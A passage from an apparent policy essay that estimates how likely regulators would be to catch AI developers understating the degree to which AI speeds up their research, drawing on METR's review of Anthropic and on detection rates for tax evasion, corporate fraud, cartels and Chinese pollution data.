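These figures are probably somewhat low, because they assume AI made no difference before October 2025, although programmers were already using it by then. But an honest assessor with METR's access could defend a figure well below 2 or one above 2.

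Assessors can also disagree about what they are measuring. METR worked with experts to define a "3X acceleration of progress" as carefully as they could for its pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), but some participants still seem to have understood the term differently. A law that required companies to report a speedup would face the same difficulty, and a company could choose whichever reading suited it.

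### What outsiders can see

Readers of METR's assessment can check much less than METR could. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table describing what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

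Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and the public couldn't tell the difference. Publishing everything might not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

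Research speedup is even harder to check without inside data. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could support a different interpretation, in which progress jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

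Public benchmarks can show that AI progress has sped up without showing why. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved about two to three times as fast as other models, though it could not determine a precise growth rate. If progress sped up because companies had discovered a better kind of model, the speedup would count towards *s* only if AI had helped with the discovery.

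Revenue is easier to observe but is an even less direct measure of research speed. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth would speed up even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year to OpenAI's three- to fourfold, was becoming a larger part of the total.

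A better measure would separate how much progress came from better methods and how much from more computing power. To do this, an assessor needs to know how much computing power each model used. Reliable public figures for recent models are hard to find, so outsiders often have to guess.

Errors in those guesses lead directly to errors in estimates of research progress. If an outsider believes a model used ten times as much computing power as it did, they will think its methods are a tenth as efficient as they are. If the overestimate grows from one model to the next, they will also think methods are improving more slowly than they are. Companies could remove this error by disclosing training compute, but an assessor would still need scores for unreleased models, the dates when staff began using them, tests hard enough to measure further progress, and a way to estimate what the company would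 have achieved without AI.

### Why employees report a speedup of 12

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure than METR's in informal emoji polls on Slack. Their average answer for October was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR considered the polls very loose evidence.

The two figures can both be right, since a doubling of capability growth takes a staff speedup of about 10 on Cotra's estimate. The same formula shows how much an error by the staff would matter. If better methods and additional chips again each supply half of the growth, a staff speedup of 12 gives an *s* of about 2.2. If employees overestimate their speedup by a factor of two and the true figure is 6, *s* is about 1.7. The square root in the formula shrinks the error, but *s* still falls from above 2 to below it.

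Staff may not have meant the quantity the formula needs. Cotra describes a tenfold speedup as a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, so they think, read and talk ten times faster as well as code faster. That is worth more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people have to coordinate. An employee who votes for 12 after watching AI finish a programming task in an afternoon may mean something narrower, such as faster coding.

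Similar doubts arose over earlier surveys at Anthropic. Heavy users in one survey reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x, and some commenters in a LessWrong thread started by wunan suspected that the numbers were inflated. When Anthropic later reported a 4x productivity gain with Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the number meant. On one straightforward reading, AI assistance would be as valuable to the company as having its technical staff work without AI but do everything, including meetings, four times faster. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

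People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%.

The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's staff work now. METR ran the follow-up to update the result, and the raw data showed some evidence of a speedup. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several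 AI agents at once.

In a later METR survey (2026), respondents said AI tools made them a median of 3 times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, around when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups differed, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about what people remember.

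Counting output avoids the problem of memory, but output is hard to convert into a speedup. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A regulator might find the number of lines easy to verify, but it would need several disputed assumptions to estimate *s* from that number.

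### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version that METR also read was just below 2, and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

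METR also worked through figures in the private version and found that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling, and METR thought in its companion review that the July models might already have crossed it.

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had given a reason to think the true value was even lower. Nobody has shown that the statement was false or that Anthropic believed it was. But readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. If an assessor's estimate is 1.97, with an error of 0.3 in either direction (an invented figure), there is about a 46% chance that the true value is 2 or more. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausibly above 2" would both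 describe that estimate fairly, and a company can publish whichever it prefers.

Cotra read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, but not the redacted evidence, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors only that it might soon cross it. A regulator would have to show that a company in this kind of disagreement was lying.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic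 had mistakenly counted one missing response as a negative one.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen nothing else, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

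The miscounted answer shows that a reviewer with access to the underlying responses can catch an error that other readers would miss. Nothing suggests that Anthropic made the error deliberately, and METR expected the company to revise the report.

### Four steps from a false report to a fine

These cases help to fill in the four chances that make up the detection probability:

p = P(check) × P(contradiction) × P(proof) × P(sanction)

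Each chance assumes that the steps before it have succeeded, and proof here means showing that the company knew its report was false.

METR carried out all its checks at Anthropic with the company's agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Later evaluators got much more access, but a company planning to understate its speedup might not invite evaluators in.

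The amount of work need not stop a regulator from checking every report, because two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a person-year and there are only a few frontier developers. The legal power to demand the data and enough skilled people to interpret it would be harder to get. No government has yet tried to check a speedup figure, so there is no evidence on how often one would.

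METR's results give a rough idea of whether a check would contradict a false report. If the confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 came from a bell curve, σ would be about 0.33, but that covers only the uncertainty in the scores. METR also said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. If that wider range has an 80% to 90% chance of containing the truth, σ is between 0.5 and 0.7. The invented value of 0.4 used earlier was, if anything, slightly optimistic.

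Suppose that a company with a true speedup of 2.1 reports 1.9, and that the regulator sets its margin so that it wrongly flags only 5% of honest companies. A check would flag the false report about 15% of the time if σ is 0.33, and 9% to 11% if σ is 0.5 to 0.7. If the true speedup were 3.0 and the company still reported 1.9, the chance would be about 95% with a σ of 0.33 and 47% to 71% with a σ of 0.5 to 0.7. These figures assume that the assessor gets the same access as METR and that the company's data are complete and have not been falsified, but a company that lies about its speedup may also tamper with the evidence.

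Proving what a company knew requires evidence of what it believed. In the August report, Anthropic wrote down an estimate and its doubts about it, which suggests that such evidence can exist. But if a document gives a central figure, a reason to think that figure is too high and an admission that the true value may be higher, it can be summarized honestly in several ways. A company could defend any of those summaries, particularly under a law such as SB 53 that excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if managers had settled on 2.4 internally and reported 1.9. No case of that kind has been published, so the chance of proving one is unknown. A company that expected an investigation could also reduce that chance by never settling on a single number.

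No law yet requires companies to report their speedup, so there is no evidence about the chance of a sanction. Anthropic's wording in August drew some public criticism, but no regulator had a reporting requirement to enforce.

A final example combines the four steps. All the chances in it are invented except the second, the 11% flag rate. Suppose that a regulator checks every report, a check flags 11% of small lies, investigators prove knowledge in a third of the flagged cases and always clear honest companies, and officials impose a fine in three quarters of the proven cases. Then *p* is 2.75%, and the break-even fine is about 36 times the gain, or roughly $18 billion for a company that expects to gain $500 million by reporting 1.9.

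## How often are false self-reports caught in other fields?

Three of the four probabilities in the last example were invented. Authorities in other fields have checked many kinds of statement, and researchers have used their records to estimate two rates. The misreporting rate is how much of what people report is false, and the detection rate is the share of offences that somebody exposes. A high misreporting rate suggests that people expect to get away with misreporting, but only a detection rate measures part of *p* directly.

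### Income that nobody else reports

The US tax authority, the IRS, regularly estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. For tax year 2022, the latest available, the gap was $696 billion, or about 15% of all tax owed, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Underreporting on returns filed on time made up $539 billion of it. The IRS was due to publish an update in autumn 2025 but has delayed it.

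The estimates for individuals come from audits of a random sample of tax returns. Ordinary audits concentrate on suspicious returns, so estimates based on them would overstate how common cheating is. The audits behind the 2022 figure covered returns from 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumed that people's honesty had not changed since.

The IRS also sorts income by "visibility", meaning how far someone other than the taxpayer reports it or withholds tax from it. Employers report wages and withhold tax from them, and only 1% of that income is misreported. The rate is 6% for income that others report without withholding tax, and 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as the earnings of many small businesses.

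US tax law does not set a lower penalty for hiding business income than for hiding wages, so fines cannot explain the difference. Honest mistakes might explain some of it, because a shop owner has to keep accounts and work out expenses, which leaves more room for error than copying a figure from an employer's form. People who want to hide income may also choose work that lets them do so. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from error.

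The main weakness of the US estimates is that auditors miss a lot of underreporting. In the 2014–2016 data, they found individual underreporting worth $145 billion a year. The IRS statistically adjusted for differences in examiners' skill and experience, which raised the estimate to $278 billion. If the adjustment is right, trained examiners with legal powers to demand records found only about half of the underreported tax. But the IRS has not studied what accounts for the other half, and it publishes no margin of error for the tax gap.

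The IRS expects to eventually collect about $90 billion, or 13%, of the 2022 tax gap. Some of that is tax that people declared honestly but paid late, so the share it recovers from false returns may be lower.

An experiment in Denmark, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), gives better evidence about cause and effect. It covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

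The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct. The letters changed only how likely people thought an audit was, not the penalty.

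Random assignment makes the result about audits and letters convincing. The comparison between the two kinds of income is less secure, because the study did not randomize which kind people earned, and Danish auditors presumably miss some hidden income too. The study also covers individuals, while a large company has lawyers and can spread a decision across many people.

### Frauds exposed after an auditor collapsed

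Nobody audits a random sample of companies for fraud, so researchers normally see only the frauds that are detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much goes undetected by studying what happened after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five audit firms.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, suspicion fell on all of Andersen's clients, and they soon had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) all had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Companies did not expect the collapse, so they could not have avoided fraud to prepare for it.

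Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If both groups had cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, then

detection rate = share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed

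Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators exposed fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies. The other companies must also have had a fraud rate of 6%, so normal scrutiny exposed only a third of their fraud.

The researchers made this calculation for four kinds of misconduct.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
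| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Cases in enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues rely most on the first two, because new auditors were in a good position to find accounting problems but not problems such as price fixing. Combining the two gives a detection rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

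The normal detection rate of 33% is probably an upper limit. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal rate would be 27%. The Enron scandal probably also made auditors and regulators more careful with other companies, which would make the normal rate look higher than it was.

The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues tested this with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no statistically significant difference. For shareholder lawsuits, though, the estimated ratio was still 0.63, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

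The more serious problem for estimating *p* is that exposed frauds may go unpunished. The shareholder lawsuits in the study ended in settlements, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. Dyck and colleagues also note that between 2001 and 2014 there were on average 220 securities class actions a year but only 54 SEC accounting enforcement releases. The two lists do not cover the same cases, and the releases leave out some of the SEC's actions. But if a regulator penalised about one exposed fraud in four, a detection rate of 33% would mean a *p* of about 8%.

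### Cartels and the difference between a year and a lifetime

Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or share out a market. Cartels are a useful comparison because, although the companies are not filing a false report, several people in each one know about the offence and have to keep it quiet. The most cited estimate, from Bryant and Eckard's *Price Fixing* (1991), is that US federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year.

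Bryant and Eckard had no list of undiscovered cartels, so they worked from how long the discovered ones had lasted. Their sample was 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988. If a cartel has the same chance of ending every year, its average life in years is 1 divided by that chance, so an average life of about six and a half years implies a chance of about 15% a year. Later researchers used the same kind of method and found about 13% a year for 86 European Commission cases and 24% for more than 200 cartels in developing countries.

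Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us ...*, showed that many people had misread these figures. A cartel can end because the authorities catch it or because its members fall out. From how long cartels last, we can estimate only the combined chance of the two, so 15% is the highest the yearly chance of discovery could be, and the true figure could be far lower. Harrington admits making the same mistake in earlier work.

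Their formula also shows that the yearly figure is a poor guide to the share of cartels that the authorities ever catch. The next table keeps the combined chance of ending at 15% a year and assumes that a cartel is as easy to discover in the year it collapses as in any other year.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels ever discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% |
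| 10% | 5.6% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% |

Discovered cartels would have the same average lifespan in all four rows, so data on duration cannot be used to distinguish between the rows. A group of economists cited such studies in a US court brief as suggesting that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei reply that the studies provide no basis for any such estimate.

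Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a method from ecology that doesn't rely on duration. A biologist can estimate how likely a fish is to be caught by tagging some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in later catches. Ormosi treated companies that the European Commission had caught as the tagged fish. The data covered 110 cases up to 2005, involving 492 companies, 94 of which had offended more than once. The estimated yearly chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%.

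These estimates could be too high or too low. The data leave out companies that the Commission never caught, which are probably better at hiding, so the average for all cartels may be lower. But the method also counts a company as having escaped detection in the years between two cartels, even if it was behaving honestly then, which would make the estimates too low.

Ormosi's abstract describes the result as evidence that "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered", but the estimates are yearly. A cartel with a constant 15% chance of discovery each year has a 62% chance of being discovered within six years. Davies and Ormosi later used simulations to estimate the total harm from cartels. By their cautious estimates, undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels would account for at most a third of the harm that cartels actually do. This result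 depends on the assumptions in the simulations, so its closeness to the figure for corporate fraud may be a coincidence.

The difference between a yearly and a lifetime chance matters for speedup reports because a company may need to understate its figure for only a few months. At 15% a year, the chance of discovery within six months is about 8%. A regulator could still discover the lie afterwards, but only if the evidence survived and someone looked for it.

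### Air quality readings in China

A study of air pollution in China shows what can happen when automatic measurement replaces self-reporting. Local governments used to send air quality data to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. In the 2010s the central government installed stations that measured pollution automatically and transmitted the readings directly.

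Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Stations switched over on different dates, so the researchers could make 654 comparisons of readings just before and after a switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped at so many stations on exactly the days the equipment changed.

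A rise of 35% means the earlier reports had averaged about 74% of the automatic readings. A company that understated a speedup of 2.1 by the same proportion would report about 1.6. Some of the gap may come from differences between the old and new measurement methods rather than falsified data. The size of the jump also does not show who changed the numbers or how often anyone was punished. The jump is therefore evidence about misreporting but does not provide a direct estimate of *p*.

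### Visibility and the size of the fine

In the tax and pollution studies, misreporting closely tracks how much the authorities can see. Americans misreport 1% of their wages but 55% of their least visible income, although the penalties are the same. Danish taxpayers cheated on figures that only they knew. Chinese pollution readings changed when a machine took over the reporting, although the switch itself brought no new fine.

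It is harder to say whether visibility matters *more* than the size of the fine, because none of these studies varied the fine. For the same reason, they don't prove that fines don't work. The expected-penalty model also predicts these results. If an employer's report raises the chance of catching hidden wages from 4% (an invented figure) to almost 100%, a legislature would have to make the fine about 25 times as large to get the same expected penalty without the report. Legislatures rarely change fines by that much, but a new source of information can change the chance of detection by that much almost immediately.

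The Danish letters support this interpretation. They raised people's estimate of *p* without changing *F*, and people responded only where the tax authority could not already see the income. The studies therefore give no reason to abandon the formula, but they suggest that governments have more room to increase *p* than *F*.

### How research speedup compares

Research speedup belongs in the IRS's category of income with little or no outside reporting, because nobody outside the company has a record of how fast its research would have gone without AI. Outsiders have more evidence about chips and released models, since a cloud provider could tell a regulator how many chips a company rents, and anyone can test the models the company releases.

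The 55% tax figure comes from a very large number of small businesses and includes honest errors, so it doesn't show that AI companies would hide 55% of their speedup, or that 55% of them would lie. Large companies with auditors, boards and lawyers are a closer match to AI companies. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies (range 7% to 14%) commit securities fraud in an average year. That estimate covers companies in general, though, and a company just above a speedup threshold could have more reason than most to lie.

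China's solution, measuring particles in the air with instruments, is not available for speedup either. Speedup is defined partly by what would have happened without the AI systems, which no instrument can observe.

Many offences in other fields also leave evidence that surfaces later. A company that invents revenue eventually has to explain where the cash is, and a customer who overpaid a cartel can compare prices before and after it broke up. Waiting would help assessors of speedup a little, because they could see later models and estimate the trend from more data. They would still disagree about how much of the acceleration came from AI, just as METR and Anthropic's own staff did with extensive internal data. If a company reported 1.9 instead of 2.1, the truth might therefore never become obvious.

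Two differences make speedup reports easier to check. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine every report, whereas no tax authority can examine every return. Many of the developers' employees also know something about how fast the research is going.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) covers all the reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of them, while investors, auditors and the SEC were not the main detectors. People with access to information or the prospect of a financial reward were significantly more likely to come forward. The sample contains only frauds that were exposed, so it doesn't show how often employees stay silent.

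The chance that a false report is exposed could depend on how many people know it is false. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of telling a regulator in a given year, and they decide independently (both assumptions are invented). The chance that at least one comes forward that year is about 10% if 10 people know and about 63% if 100 people know.

In practice these chances would probably be lower. Employees of an AI company may own shares in it, fear for their careers or follow their colleagues, so their decisions are not independent. Most also know only part of what matters. A programmer may know that AI has made their own work ten times faster, but that is compatible with an honest report of 1.4 or 2.1. To prove a lie, somebody would have to know which figure the managers believed when they filed the report, and perhaps only a dozen people do. Corporate frauds and cartels also need several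 insiders to keep a secret, and many still seem to escape detection.

### A range for the detection probability

A reasonable range for *p* is 1% to 20% if the government has made speedup reports compulsory and can demand the evidence behind them. Without those powers, *p* would be close to zero.

The low end applies to a small lie and infrequent checks. For a company at 2.1 that reports 1.9, the four steps worked through earlier gave a *p* of 2.75% if the regulator checked every report. If the regulator checked only one report in three, *p* would be about 0.9%.

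The high end is for a large lie and a regulator that checks every report. If a company's true figure is 3.0 and it reports 1.9, an assessor with METR's level of access would flag the report about 47% to 71% of the time. With the same invented chances of proof (one third) and punishment (three quarters) as before, *p* is between 12% and 18%.

The chance that a corporate fraud is exposed and penalised seems to be about 8% if regulators penalise one exposed case in four, and about 17% if they penalise half. For cartels, the yearly chance of conviction in the United States and Europe is at most about 13% to 17%. A *p* of 20% is therefore already slightly above these figures. A government that expected more would need a reason to think speedup was easier to police than accounting or price fixing.

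Calculations below that require a single value use 5%. This is near the middle of the range in proportional terms, at about five times the low end and a quarter of the high end. The next table converts the range into break-even fines.

| Situation | p | Break-even fine |
|---|---|---|
| Small lie, infrequent checks | 1% | 100 times the gain |
| Working value | 5% | 20 times the gain |
| Large lie, every report checked | 20% | 5 times the gain |

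The evidence for this range is weak. The chance that a check would flag a false report is based on data on research speedup from one company that cooperated, and the chances of proof and punishment are guesses. In a particular case, *p* could be well above 20% if a leaked email showed managers agreeing to report a false number, or below 1% if the company falsified its logs.

Detection rates from other fields are also likely to be too high to apply to research speedup. Researchers can estimate these rates only where enough of the truth eventually comes out, through an audit, a bankruptcy or a confession. That may not happen with research speedup, and a company deciding what to report would know that.

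## What would a company gain by understating its speedup?

A company gains from understating its speedup only if reporting the true figure would have consequences it wants to avoid. If reporting a high figure has no consequences, the gain, *G*, is close to zero. That is roughly the legal position today, since no law requires companies to report the figure or imposes duties based on it. At the working detection probability of 5%, the break-even fine is 20 times *G*, so an error of $1 billion in estimating *G* changes the fine by $20 billion.

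### What a high figure could set off

The mildest consequence of reporting a large speedup is more scrutiny. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a doubling of the rate of progress can lead to an outside review, but the commitment to delay development probably wouldn't apply while OpenAI is close behind. The policy therefore gives Anthropic little financial reason to keep its reported speedup below 2.

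A legal limit on research would hurt a company much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If a high reported speedup triggered such a limit, an honest company could lose months of research. Under IFP's gentler proposal, the government would respond to speedups above a threshold by encouraging companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work, new applications or serving customers. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and might even sell more of them.

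A low figure also keeps information from rivals. A company that reports a speedup of 3 tells its competitors that large gains are possible, and they may put more money into finding out how. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. This benefit mostly disappears if the report goes confidentially to a regulator.

Finally, a high figure could alarm the public. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that some investors worried before Anthropic's listing about growing public hostility to AI and a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress. IFP fears that a backlash could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centres. But such measures would hurt the whole industry, so a company that prevents them by hiding its figure gets only part of the benefit.

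### The value of a month

Anthropic is the best case for estimating the cost of a delay because it had to publish accounts before selling shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier. Revenue therefore grew 47% in three months, or about 13.6% a month, and averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter.

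Suppose a restriction stops this growth for one month, after which sales immediately catch up. Anthropic's revenue that month would be $5.65 billion instead of $6.42 billion, a loss of about $770 million. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that margin, the lost profit would be about $116 million.

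Sales might not catch up so quickly. If they stay a month behind for a year, the company earns in each month what it would have earned in the month before. Over the year, it repeats the starting month and never reaches the last one:

lost revenue = monthly revenue after a year − monthly revenue now

If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, monthly revenue would reach $26.2 billion after a year. The delay would then cost $20.6 billion in revenue, or $3.1 billion in profit at the same margin. With growth of 20% a quarter, it would cost $6.1 billion in revenue and $0.9 billion in profit. Neither rate is a forecast, and growth has already fallen from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

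Another method starts from the company's market value. Anthropic sold its shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, even though it made an operating loss in the third quarter, so investors were paying mainly for future profits. If they require a return of 12% a year (an assumption), a one-month delay in all those profits lowers their present value by about 1%, or $15 billion. This estimate is only as reliable as the share price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened 34% above the offer price. That briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, which would raise the loss from a month's delay to about $20 billion.

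The same calculation gives about $8.5 billion a month for OpenAI, using the valuation of roughly $852 billion implied by figures PitchBook (2026) published in June. SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion in November, but its market value is a poor guide to the value of its AI research because it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

| Assumption about a one-month delay at Anthropic | Cost |
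|---|---|
| Growth stops for a month, then sales catch up at once | $116 million |
| Sales stay a month behind for a year, with growth of 20% a quarter | $0.9 billion |
| Sales stay a month behind for a year, with growth of 47% a quarter | $3.1 billion |
| All future profits arrive a month late | $15 billion |

The last figure is too high for most restrictions, because a limit on research would not delay sales of models that customers already use. The other three may be too low. A company that has already committed to paying for its chips saves little when it loses a sale, so each dollar of lost revenue could reduce its profit by more than 15 cents. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's existing deals require it to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the next 12 months, or nearly $6 billion a month. But Anthropic could probably find another use for chips that a research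 limit left idle, since it needed computing power badly enough in the third quarter to pay extra for $5 billion of it at short notice.

To calculate *G*, a company would multiply the value of a month by the number of months it expects to save and by the chance that an honest report would bring the restriction. With a monthly cost of $3.1 billion, a three-month restriction and a 20% chance that the government imposes it (the last two numbers are invented), *G* is about $1.9 billion.

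### Three scenarios

The following scenarios cover the plausible range.

| Gain | What would have to be true | Break-even fine if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | A high figure brings audits and paperwork but no delay | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | A high figure delays new models by a few weeks | $20 billion |
| $100 billion | A high figure costs the company more than six months, or a real chance of dominating the market | $2 trillion |

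To gain even the smallest amount, $50 million, a company would have to be avoiding fairly heavy duties. METR's eleven-week investigation took about half a person-year of work, which costs far less than that. Employing 100 extra people for a year at $500,000 each (invented numbers) would cost $50 million.

A company could gain $1 billion by understating its speedup if that let it avoid even a short delay. Anthropic would lose about that much if its sales ran a month behind for a year at the slower growth rate, or about ten days behind at the faster one. Any law that made a company wait for a safety review before continuing its research could cause such a delay.

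For Anthropic, $100 billion is 6.7% of its value at listing. If each month's delay in profits lowers that value by 1%, a restriction would have to delay all of the company's profits by more than six months to cost that much. Understating its speedup could also be worth $100 billion to a company if it improved the company's position relative to its rivals. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the company believes that dominating the market would be worth $2 trillion more than being one of several successful developers. If understating its speedup raises its chance of dominating by five percentage points, the lie is worth $100 billion.

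### Small leads and large risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why competitors might take extreme risks for a small advantage. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down, and the team with the highest capability minus care wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

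With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on

care = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care than this, the other team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Care in the model is also the probability of avoiding disaster. If the leader's advantage is 0.1 and enmity is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2, the same lead allows it to cut that chance to 50%.

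The model concerns safety precautions, but a company in such a race would similarly treat a possible fine as a risk worth taking to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Publishing speedup figures could therefore make a race more dangerous, and a company that wanted to keep its figure secret could make that argument in good faith.

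A later model by The Anh Han and colleagues, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), includes the risk that a team suffers a setback or a reprimand for unsafe behaviour. They found that the length of the race matters a great deal, and that teams that ignore safety tend to win when dominance can be achieved quickly. A fine for a false speedup report would come only after an investigation and probably a court case, so it too would deter least in a short race.

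### When success puts a company beyond punishment

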